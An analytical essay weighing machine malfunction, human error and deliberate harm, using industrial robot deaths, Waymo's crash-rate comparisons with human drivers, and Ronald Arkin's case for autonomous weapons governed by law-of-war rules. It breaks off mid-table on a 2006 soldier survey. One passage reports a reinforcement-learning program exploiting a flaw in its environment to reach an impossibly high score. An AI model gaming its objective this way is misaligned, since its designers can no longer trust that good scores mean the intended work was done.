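# Machine Malfunction, Human Error and Deliberate Harm: Which Is More Dangerous, and How to Weigh Them

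## What is being compared: malfunction, mistake and deliberate harm

Safety engineers, lawyers and military ethicists compare machine malfunction, human error and deliberate harm as causes of death and injury when someone proposes giving a machine a job in which mistakes can kill, such as driving a truck, operating on a patient or choosing what a missile hits. A robot that malfunctions and kills a worker has made no choice, while a person who kills may have done so by mistake or on purpose. Which of the three is most dangerous depends on what "dangerous" means, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the word.

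### Four senses of "more dangerous"

Risk analysts usually measure danger by expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chemical company can move its tanks with human crews or with an automated system. On each job, a crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that kills one person, while the system has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fault that kills 500. The expected harm is 1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 deaths per job for the crews and 1/1,000,000 × 500 = 0.0005 for the system, so the crews are twice as dangerous by this measure.

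Someone who cares most about the worst case will rank them the other way round, since a crew's mistake kills one person and the system's fault kills 500. Tail risk is the probability of rare, very large losses, and an average or a good record can hide it. Over 10,000 jobs the crews would kill about ten people, while the system would have a 99 percent chance of killing nobody, and a manager who looked only at that record would think the system close to perfect. A regulator who oversees a thousand such plants, and so ten million jobs, should expect about ten disasters and 5,000 dead with the system, against 10,000 dead with crews. If every copy of the system can have the same fault, the disasters may happen close together.

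A harm may also be more dangerous because it is harder to prevent. A fence and a power switch will stop a malfunctioning robot arm, but a determined attacker looks for a way around them. On the other hand, the prospect of prison deters some attackers but does not prevent malfunctions.

People also call one killing morally worse than another, even when the same number of people die. Counting deaths cannot settle that judgement, and philosophers disagree about how much weight intention deserves. The other three senses concern matters of fact, at least once people agree on what counts as harm and how to add it up.

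### Five kinds of harm

A malfunction occurs when a machine does not behave as its designers and operators intended, because a part broke, the software had a fault or the machine met a situation it could not handle. Human error is harm that a person causes without meaning to, through misjudgement, inattention or a false belief. Deliberate harm, or malice, is harm that a person intends, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A robber who shoots a guard to get at a safe intends to hurt the guard, even if he bears him no grudge.

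This leaves out two cases in which the machine works. One is misuse, a form of deliberate harm in which a person uses the machine to do the harm. It belongs in a separate category because better engineering does not reduce it. A drone that flies further and aims more accurately has fewer accidents, but it is also a better weapon.

In the other case, a working machine does something harmful that nobody chose. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a high score. Such a program sometimes reaches an impossibly high score by exploiting a flaw in its environment. According to the paper, the program does not know that it is breaking the rules and is only doing what its designers specified. No part has failed, so there is nothing to repair. The problem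 is that the designers specified something different from what they wanted.

| Kind of harm | Did the machine work as built? | Did a person mean the harm? | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | No | No | A sounder machine, or a barrier around it |
| Human error | Yes, or there was no machine | No | Training, rest, a second person checking |
| Deliberate harm | There need be no machine | Yes | Deterring or restraining the person |
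| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Keeping the machine out of that person's hands |
| Unchosen course | Yes | No | A different goal or rule for the machine |

Williams and Yampolskiy tried a similar sorting on 92 incidents from a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. Two of the eight seem misplaced. In one, a program in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players, and in the other, bots that edit Wikipedia kept making competing edits. Nobody seems to have set out to hurt anyone in either case, so both fit better as unchosen courses, which leaves six. The database holds only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so these shares are weak evidence of how common each kind is, and they don't measure how many people each kind hurt.

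### Cases that are hard to sort

A surgeon whose hand slips and cuts an artery has made an error, and a driver who steers into a crowd to kill people has misused a car. These cases are easy to classify only because the descriptions include what the person intended. When a witness sees a car leave the road and hit people, the driver may have intended it (misuse), mistaken the accelerator for the brake (error), or pressed a brake that failed (malfunction). Investigators have to find out which happened before the crash can be classified.

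Robotic surgery raises the same problem, because a fault in the robotic arm and a surgeon's mistake at the controls can cause the same injury. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) mentions Stephen Pettitt, who died after a routine operation in which, according to evidence at a 2018 trial, a medical robot played some part.

Harm from autonomous weapons is even harder to classify. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. With a human in the loop, the machine instead waits for a person's approval before each action. Suppose an autonomous weapon is programmed to attack any vehicle carrying a certain type of radar, and it destroys a civilian truck. If the sensor mistook a stray reflection for the radar, the weapon malfunctioned. If the truck did carry that type of radar, the weapon worked as programmed but hit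 the wrong target. Nobody chose that outcome, but whoever wrote the rule made an error. If the commander knew about such trucks and wanted them destroyed with their drivers, it is misuse. A human in the loop might have stopped the strike in the first two cases. But that person can also misread the screen and approve the wrong target, so requiring approval adds an opportunity for human error while it removes others.

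A machine's purpose also affects how much harm a fault does. A serious fault in a conveyor belt would probably ruin some stock, but an equally serious one in a weapon can kill people. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. Schneier and Ottenheimer describe a robotic anti-aircraft cannon that killed nine South African soldiers in 2007 when it swung about and fired dozens of rounds in less than a second, possibly because of a software failure.

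The death usually listed as the first killing by a robot is a good test of the five classes. Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Litton Systems had designed and made the plant's storage system, which kept parts on high racks and moved them with one-ton transfer vehicles. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams entered the third level of the storage area on 26 January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. (Other accounts give 25 January.) Schneier and Ottenheimer write that workers had judged the robot too slow and that it kept working silently as it hit him. His family claimed that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

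The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), wrote that a "malfunctioning robotic machine" struck Williams. That may be too simple, because the malfunction explains why he was among the racks but not why the vehicle hit him. A vehicle that cannot detect people will hit someone in its path even when it works perfectly. On that reading, the design caused his death. A jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty and awarded $10 million; Litton later settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had failed to put Williams through the training Litton provided and had let him go in while the lockout system, which shuts the machinery down when someone is inside, was off. Those would be human errors. The two courts held that Litton had no claim to indemnity from Ford in any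 event, so they did not need to decide whether the allegations were true. The death can therefore be attributed to a malfunction, a bad design or an employer's mistake, and millions of dollars depended on the choice.

Kenji Urada died in similar circumstances at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in Japan in 1981, when he went to inspect a malfunctioning robot and got in its way. Schneier and Ottenheimer quote the author Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote that the robot "determined" that pushing the worker into an adjacent machine was the most efficient way to eliminate a threat. The death can be explained without any such decision, because an arm repeating a fixed movement will push a man standing in its path into whatever is next to him.

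Since most accidents have several causes, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend studying the properties of the whole system around an accident instead of looking for one root cause. This advice is sensible, and it limits the use of the five classes, which are best read as a list of things someone could have changed. In the Williams case, those were the vehicle, the design and the entry procedure.

### What the count of robot deaths can settle

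*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the main American count. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a federal census of deaths at work for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read the records to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the record describes a robot making contact with the worker while moving under its own power. The records mention maintenance in 24 cases. Of the 17 records that specify the type of maintenance, 12 describe clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Williams's death, a decade before the period began, followed much the same pattern, in which a machine stops doing its job and then moves when a person goes in to deal with it.

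The count of 41 is probably too low. The census had no separate code for robots, some of its descriptions are very short, and Layne believes that his keywords missed cases. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, a larger number for a shorter period. A looser definition of "robot" may account for the difference; Layne notes that no unambiguous definition exists. Records from before 1992 are less complete. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described a death later than Williams's as the first publicly documented one in the United States.

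Even a complete count would not show how dangerous robots are. That requires an error rate, which is the number of harmful failures divided by exposure, such as miles driven, attacks carried out or, here, hours that people spend within reach of a robot. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period he studied and 22 in the second, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to about 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell but does not prove it, because the installation figures cover the whole world while the deaths cover one country, and Layne had no figures for the hours.

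Adjusting for exposure can greatly change a comparison. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 robot accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing and 14 in services and construction, a ratio of about 25 to 1. But manufacturing uses 89 percent of industrial robots. Dividing each count by its share of the robots gives roughly 4.0 accidents per percentage point in manufacturing and 1.3 elsewhere, which reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1. Adjusting for the hours people spent beside each robot might change it again, but those hours are unknown.

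Falling counts can mislead in the same way. Yearly deaths in American farming dropped from around 1,000 in the early 1990s to fewer than 600 in 2019, but according to *REDECA*, a review of AI in workplace safety, this was mainly because fewer people worked on farms, and the rate of fatal incidents stagnated. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found that yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the period, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. The label "robot-related" can also mislead. About a fifth of the 1,076 claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for instance from lifting robot parts, and 202 involved a robot with its power off, so few of these can have been malfunctions.

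The federal census that Layne searched also records homicides. *Indicators of Workplace Violence, 2019* (Harrell, Langton and colleagues, 2022) reports 17,865 workplace homicides between 1992 and 2019, more than 400 for every death on Layne's list. The two totals come from very different amounts of exposure, since most workers deal with other people all day and few work within reach of a robot, so the ratio does not show that malice is hundreds of times more dangerous than machinery. A gunman who killed a shop assistant was also not doing a job that a robot might have done instead. Someone deciding whether to replace a welder with a robot needs the human baseline, the rate of harm by people doing the same task in the same conditions, which none of these counts provides.

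## Error rates and the evidence from driverless cars

Driving is one dangerous task for which there is a human crash rate to compare machines against. American police record crashes, highway agencies estimate how far people drive, and since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving their driverless cars. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Those miles are enough to compare its rate of injury crashes with the human rate, though death rates are harder to compare.

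### What goes into an error rate

Anyone who calculates an error rate has to decide what to count as a failure, what to divide the failures by, and which people to use as the human baseline. These decisions can change the result severalfold.

Until June 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, made companies report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else. Human drivers usually don't report a scraped bumper. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them to the police. Counting all 736 gives a crash rate more than four times as high as counting only those 159. A change in reporting rules can also make the cars look safer. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now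 has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Between those years, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage, so better driving probably explains only part of the fall.

Researchers usually divide crashes by miles, but this can also mislead. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate will look twice as high if the analyst counts crashes for human drivers and crashed cars for driverless ones.

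Robotaxis also drive empty between customers. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and has 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver. Each passenger mile then takes two miles of driving, so the rate per passenger mile is 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 of the human rate, a reduction of 64 percent. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate the real figure, because neither Waymo nor the highway agencies separate miles driven with a passenger from miles driven without one.

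The usual human baseline is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Nobody knows how many miles those people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If they drive 90 percent of all miles, for example, they would have to account for only 29 percent of crashes (0.9 × 0.32) to match a machine that crashes 68 percent less often than average. The drivers covering the other 10 percent of miles would then have to have about 22 times as many crashes per mile as the careful ones.

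Professional drivers are another possible baseline. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but the cars had covered less than two million miles by then, and Waymo considers the public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers still too limited for a full comparison. The age of the car is easier to account for. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

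### Errors that someone catches in time

A crash rate leaves out every error that someone corrected before it did any harm. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that developers tend to compare a machine's single attempt with a person's, although people often notice and correct their mistakes. In their example, a person fails at a task 5 percent of the time and fails to recover from 5 percent of those failures, so the relevant failure rate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A robot that failed only 3 percent of the time but never noticed its failures would do better than the person on first attempts but have 12 times as many uncorrected failures.

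The multiplication works only if the second 5 percent is the chance of failing to recover after an error has happened. Whatever caused the error may also hinder recovery. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin discuss gloveboxes, sealed containers in which people or robots sort radioactive waste, often through a clouded window. An operator who picks up the wrong object because he cannot see it clearly may not notice the mistake for the same reason. If poor visibility makes half of all recoveries fail, the final rate is 2.5 percent instead of 0.25 percent. Some errors, such as cutting through the wall that keeps the radiation in, also allow no second attempt.

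A driver who drifts out of lane may have a second or two to steer back, and other people prevent some crashes by braking or swerving. Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. The crash record therefore reflects these people's actions as well as the car's performance. A machine with the same software could do worse in a place where nobody was available to help or get out of its way.

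### The argument for replacing the driver

The case for giving a machine someone's job can be set out as follows:

1. The machine does harm at a lower rate than the people who do the job now.
2. The conditions in which researchers measured that rate match those in which the machine will work.
3. The harms that the machine does are about as severe as the harms that people do.
4. Fewer harms are better than more.
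5. So the machine should replace the person.

This argument requires more than that the machine makes fewer mistakes, which is only its first premise. Driving is a good test because there is now evidence on each premise.

### Whether the machine's rate is lower

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and built the human baseline from police records and state mileage data, matching vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo had significantly lower rates than the human baseline of crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse.

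They also sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98). Waymo also had significantly fewer single-vehicle injury crashes and significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It did not do significantly worse on any type, but there may have been too few crashes of the rare types to show a difference.

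Waymo has since repeated the comparison over more miles. In its June update, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 actual. The September update covers 271.3 million miles and gives a reduction of 95 percent, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 expected and 3 actual. A percentage based on only 3 crashes is imprecise. By the usual method for rare events, a fleet that had 3 such crashes could have a true average of almost 9 over the same distance, and the reduction would then be about 85 percent, which is still large.

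Injury crashes of all severities are more common, so their breakdown by type is more reliable. The September update has these figures for the main types:

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
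| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes improved least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The other driver probably caused most of them. In the smaller set of crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead in 2. Drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40 percent less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars. That is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause these crashes by braking unexpectedly, but with so few crashes the true difference could be zero.

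All of Waymo's figures come from the company's own analyses. Kusano oversees its safety data research, and Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports. However, it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations, and the human figures come from public records. Because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. The adjusted human rate is 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82 percent. Even without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent.

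Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Before comparing crash rates, they removed duplicate reports, incidents off public roads, and cases where a person was driving or there was no real crash. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that were or might have been worth reporting to the police in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower (60 to 75), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

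Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers checked their decisions against the federal data, which showed signs of police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged too minor, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 68 percent of the reportable ones. Those percentages amount to about 180 crashes with some police involvement across all companies, somewhat more than the 159 they counted. An error of that size is too small to eliminate a gap of 68 percent.

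The study is also not wholly independent of Waymo, since the company supplied the mileage and the written descriptions of the crashes. An unreviewed preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), gives a reason to be careful with such descriptions. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the companies' accounts. In 26 of them, the record of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only 7. The companies' wording seems to have misled it. When Jang used the contact records instead, the driverless cars still did well. In serious rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal.

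The IIHS results vary considerably by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher (4 percent according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have made the rate 48 percent lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55 percent higher, so the result is almost no evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers there. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

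San Francisco matters more because it shows how much the result depends on the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives most weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while the lower IIHS figure covers the whole urban region, including Oakland. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because dense streets have more crashes, but it makes the result depend on a model of how risk varies from street to street. Even against the IIHS baseline, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent lower, though that estimate is based on only five crashes. The evidence that Waymo's rate was lower is therefore much stronger than the evidence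 for the exact size of the difference.

### Whether the conditions match

The comparisons apply to surface streets in a few cities without much snow. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data occurred. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell whether slow streets made driving easier or Waymo drove on them more. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human crashes. Its cars may therefore do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, which would put Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison.

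Outside researchers accept the results within these limits. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that the best systems crash less often than people, but that nobody can say this of the whole industry. Waymo's competitors do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Two earlier programmes shut down after serious crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

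Results from new cities are a partial test of whether Waymo's safety record carries over. Waymo included Atlanta for the first time in its June update, reporting 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had over 5.4 million miles. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2. This difference is weak evidence, because a driver with the average human rate would have had none over that distance about 30 percent of the time. The Atlanta results suggest that the system can cope with unfamiliar streets, but a city with icy roads would be a harder test.

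The software also changes. Waymo combines the miles driven by successive versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The result is an average over past versions, and the next version may be better or may contain a new fault. Human drivers also change their habits, but not across a whole city overnight.

### Whether the harms are alike, and fewer is better

A lower crash rate would mean less if the remaining crashes were worse. The evidence so far suggests that driverless-car crashes are less likely to injure someone, partly because many robotaxis are empty. In the crashes that Jang compared, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. This estimate rests on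 167 driverless-car crashes, and trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed.

Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample, 31 were empty. Of the crashes involving those empty cars, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which someone was aboard. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which benefits the public but does not show that the software drives better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 percent. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain the whole difference, but it does not show how much they contribute to the fall in injuries.

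A lower total number of harms can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. A robotaxi could protect its passengers by swerving towards people on foot, for example. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by more than injury crashes overall. Crashes could also increase despite a lower rate per mile if cheap robotaxis lead to much more driving. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but this understates its case. If its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose (1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6). This assumes that the extra traffic would not make everyone's driving more dangerous.

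Even if all four premises hold, they justify replacing the driver only if there is no better alternative. A city could lower its speed limits, or a regulator could require better braking systems in cars that people drive. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That is roughly one crash in eight, far fewer than Waymo says its own system prevents, but people can have automatic braking and still drive themselves. A further question is how much safer the machine must be before anyone insists on replacing the driver.

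### What the record can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that a good record can easily be luck. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show that they were safer than human drivers. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *N* miles is *e*<sup>−*rN*</sup>. We can be 95 percent confident that the cars' death rate is below the human rate if this probability is at most 0.05 when *r* is the human rate. That requires *rN* to be about 3, so *N* is about 3 divided by the human rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate they used, *N* is 275 million miles. At about 1.2, NHTSA's estimate for 2024, it is 250 million.

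Waymo had passed the second figure by June 2026 and nearly reached the first, but its cars had already been in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times lists three. In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo car killed one person. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car and died after being thrown into the road. In August 2026 a Waymo car was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

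The comparison should include these crashes even though the machine did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, such as someone waiting at a red light when a drunk driver hits the car from behind. Leaving out blameless crashes only for the machine would make it look safer than it is. With the fatal crashes included, the same method requires more miles, because a fleet with one or two deaths could more easily have a true rate as high as the human one.

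A better human baseline for Waymo comes from the IIHS data, which exclude freeways and cover four of the cities where Waymo operates. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice. The table shows how many million miles a fleet must drive for 95 percent confidence that it beats each human rate. The first two result columns count deaths, and the last counts the fleet's vehicles in fatal crashes.

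| Deaths or fatal involvements so far | Human rate 1.09 per 100 million | Human rate 1.2 per 100 million | Human rate 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 | 250 | 136 |
| 1 | 435 | 395 | 215 |
| 2 | 578 | 525 | 286 |
| 3 | 711 | 646 | 352 |

The San Francisco and Arizona crashes happened during the period covered by Waymo's September figures; the Dallas crash came later. If there were no other fatal crashes in that period, Waymo had two in 271 million miles, compared with about six expected at the IIHS rate. That is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 95 percent confidence standard. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

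Counting only at-fault crashes, for both human drivers and Waymo, would not settle the matter either. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were to blame, the human rate would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet with no at-fault fatal crashes would then need about 272 million miles to show a lower rate, almost exactly what Waymo had driven. The conclusion would depend on a guess about the share of human drivers at fault and on news reports about who caused three crashes.

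Waymo's few serious crashes are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95 percent because serious-injury crashes have. By Waymo's definition, the San Francisco and Arizona crashes should be among the 3 that caused serious injury or death, which would make two of the three fatal. Human drivers would be expected to have about 6 fatal crashes among 58 serious ones, or roughly one in ten. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are deadlier. Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results make a lower death rate plausible, but they come from the company's own simulations of crashes that people had, so they cannot include a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

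On surface streets in the cities studied, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. Nobody has yet shown with the same confidence that they are involved in fewer deaths. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it could reach the 352 million miles in the table by about the end of 2026. If the three known fatal crashes are still the only ones by then, that would show that its rate of fatal crashes is below the human rate, but not by how much.

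## The argument that armed robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do

Armies don't publish data comparable to Waymo's mileage, and there is no reliable count of wrongful deaths per attack for either soldiers or autonomous weapons. The argument that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians therefore rests on reasons to expect them to do better. Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that future machines could behave better than soldiers, because soldiers kill civilians for reasons that a machine need not share. He does not claim that any existing machine does so.

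### Arkin's argument

In premises, the argument runs:

1. Soldiers kill and mistreat noncombatants (civilians, prisoners and the wounded), and much of this comes from fear, anger, revenge, exhaustion, haste and unclear orders.
2. A machine has no such feelings, and it need not shoot to protect itself.
3. Engineers could build a machine that holds its fire unless the laws of war permit an attack.
4. In some kinds of fighting, that machine would break those laws less often than soldiers do, though it would still sometimes break them.
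5. Fewer noncombatants would then die.
6. So researchers should try to build it, and armies may have a duty to use it if it works.

The most original point is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing, a soldier who waits may be killed by a bomber, but one who fires may kill a family whose brakes failed. A robot could wait, because if it guessed wrong the army would lose only a machine. But this holds only while the robot stands alone. If twenty soldiers are asleep behind it, waiting puts their lives at risk, and their commander may want the robot to fire as early as a frightened soldier would.

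Arkin also expects robots to carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, to combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and to record crimes by the soldiers beside them. He thinks they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's system recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

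Premises 1 and 2 do not establish premise 4. Taking away fear removes one cause of mistakes, but a machine may make mistakes for other reasons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, warns that a machine's rare failures could be far larger than a soldier's. Arkin accepts that the outcome is uncertain. He says the "daunting problems" that remain include turning treaties into rules that software can apply and recognising who is a combatant.

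Arkin (2015) would accept a ban if researchers could not achieve the goal of reducing noncombatant casualties, and he supports a moratorium until they find out whether they can. However, he does not set a deadline or say what would count as failure. He adds that if his colleagues declared the goal unattainable even in narrow battlefield situations, he would take them to be saying that artificial intelligence itself is unattainable, so it is hard to see what result would persuade him. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he also finds it hard to imagine a moratorium happening unless the weapons clearly violate the laws of war.

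### The ethical governor

Premise 3 depends on a design that Arkin described in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the weapon, and it can block an attack but cannot start one. It handles each proposed attack in six steps:

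1. The robot's control software proposes attacking a target with a particular weapon.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements that it can check, such as "the target is a military truck" or "the target is inside a cemetery".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. If the attack breaks any of them, the governor blocks it.
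4. It looks for an order that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position, and searches for the least harmful option that would still destroy the target. If every option does more harm than the target's military value justifies, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack has passed all these checks, the governor permits the weapon to fire.

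A further component would restrict the robot's weapons after an attack did more damage than expected, as a crude substitute for guilt.

A computer can do steps 3 and 4 quickly and without anger. Step 2 is much harder. If the software labels a wedding party as a military convoy, the attack will pass the remaining checks just as an attack on a real convoy would. Step 5 is difficult because the laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but they don't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a truck would justify. A programmer or commander has to choose that number, and if it is high enough, the software will allow almost any attack.

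Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation, where it stopped a drone from attacking fighters gathered in a cemetery. Such a test can show that the rules work when the governor has the right facts, but getting those facts is often the harder part in a real war.

### What soldiers admitted in 2006

Arkin's main evidence for premise 1 is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that a US Army mental health team conducted in Iraq in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, which the team defined as unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging Iraqi property. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents, and 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

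| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
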